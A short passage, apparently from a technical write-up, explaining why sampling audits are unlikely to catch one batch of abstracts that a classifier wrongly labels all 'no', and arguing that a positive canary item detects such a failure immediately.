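An audit is a poor way to catch a single bad batch because it takes place after the labels have gone into the results and is unlikely to sample the right item. Suppose the classifier answers "no" to all 20 abstracts in one batch of the example job. An audit of 500 rejections has about a 17% chance of including any abstract from that batch, and the "no" for that abstract is usually correct, since the average batch contains only 0.84 safety papers. The chance that the audit includes a safety paper wrongly rejected in that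 batch is under 1%, whereas a positive canary would fail as soon as the reply arrived.
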